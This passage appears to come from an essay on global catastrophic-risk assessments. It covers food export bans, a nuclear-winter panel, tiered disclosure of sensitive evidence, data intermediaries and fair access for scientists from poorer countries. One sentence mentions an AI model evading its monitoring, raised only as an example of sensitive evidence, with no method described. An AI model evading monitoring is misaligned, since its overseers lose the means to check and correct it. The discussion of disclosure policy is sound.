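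Jehn also warns that export bans could spread from country to country, as they did on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007–2008. It might be worth a difficult week of negotiation for exporters and importers to agree beforehand on a text describing what such bans would do. The text would not stop a frightened government from banning exports, but that government's trading partners could cite it when they objected.

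The obstacle is that the assessment would cover nuclear war. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries, including China, supported the resolution that created the nuclear-war panel, but Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Those three governments would probably dispute any sentence about smoke from burning cities. An assessment that started from a volcanic eruption would cover most of the same questions about crops, food stocks and trade, and no government would have a policy of its own to defend.

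### Sensitive information

Open authorship is harder when the evidence could help someone cause the disaster. A study of how AI could assist an attack might contain usable instructions. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring could show others how to weaken the same safeguards.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which everyone would see the general conclusions but only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They added that a risk model's structure (the steps it includes and how they connect) is often more useful to outsiders than the exact values, which may also be more sensitive.

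Companies may also withhold information that is merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect company data and combine or anonymise it before publication. The workshop's participants cited a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because airlines hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. Such an intermediary could serve authors in every country equally, as long as the companies didn't choose who received the data.

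Secrecy already limits research on nuclear winter. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have published much lower estimates of the cooling than other researchers. Their data and code are hard to obtain, so independent scientists can't reproduce the result. Secrecy affects the climate chapter far more than the food chapters, which can rely mostly on public data.

Tiers of access could easily recreate the old imbalance among authors. Governments grant security clearances, and a Malawian scientist is unlikely to get one from Washington or London. An assessment could then have a balanced list of authors while a few Americans and Europeans wrote its most important findings from documents that nobody else had read. Cremer and Kemp also warn that people could use the threat of catastrophe to justify extreme measures. Secrecy increases that danger because outsiders could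 not check how serious the threat was.

An assessment body could reduce this problem by applying its balance rule to the group that reads the restricted material as well as to the full author list. For AI, that group could include experts from Brazil, India or Kenya who work in a secure room and sign the same confidentiality agreement as everyone else. Governments would probably refuse such access to weapons research, in which case the report should identify the findings that depend on that research and state which countries' scientists could examine the evidence.
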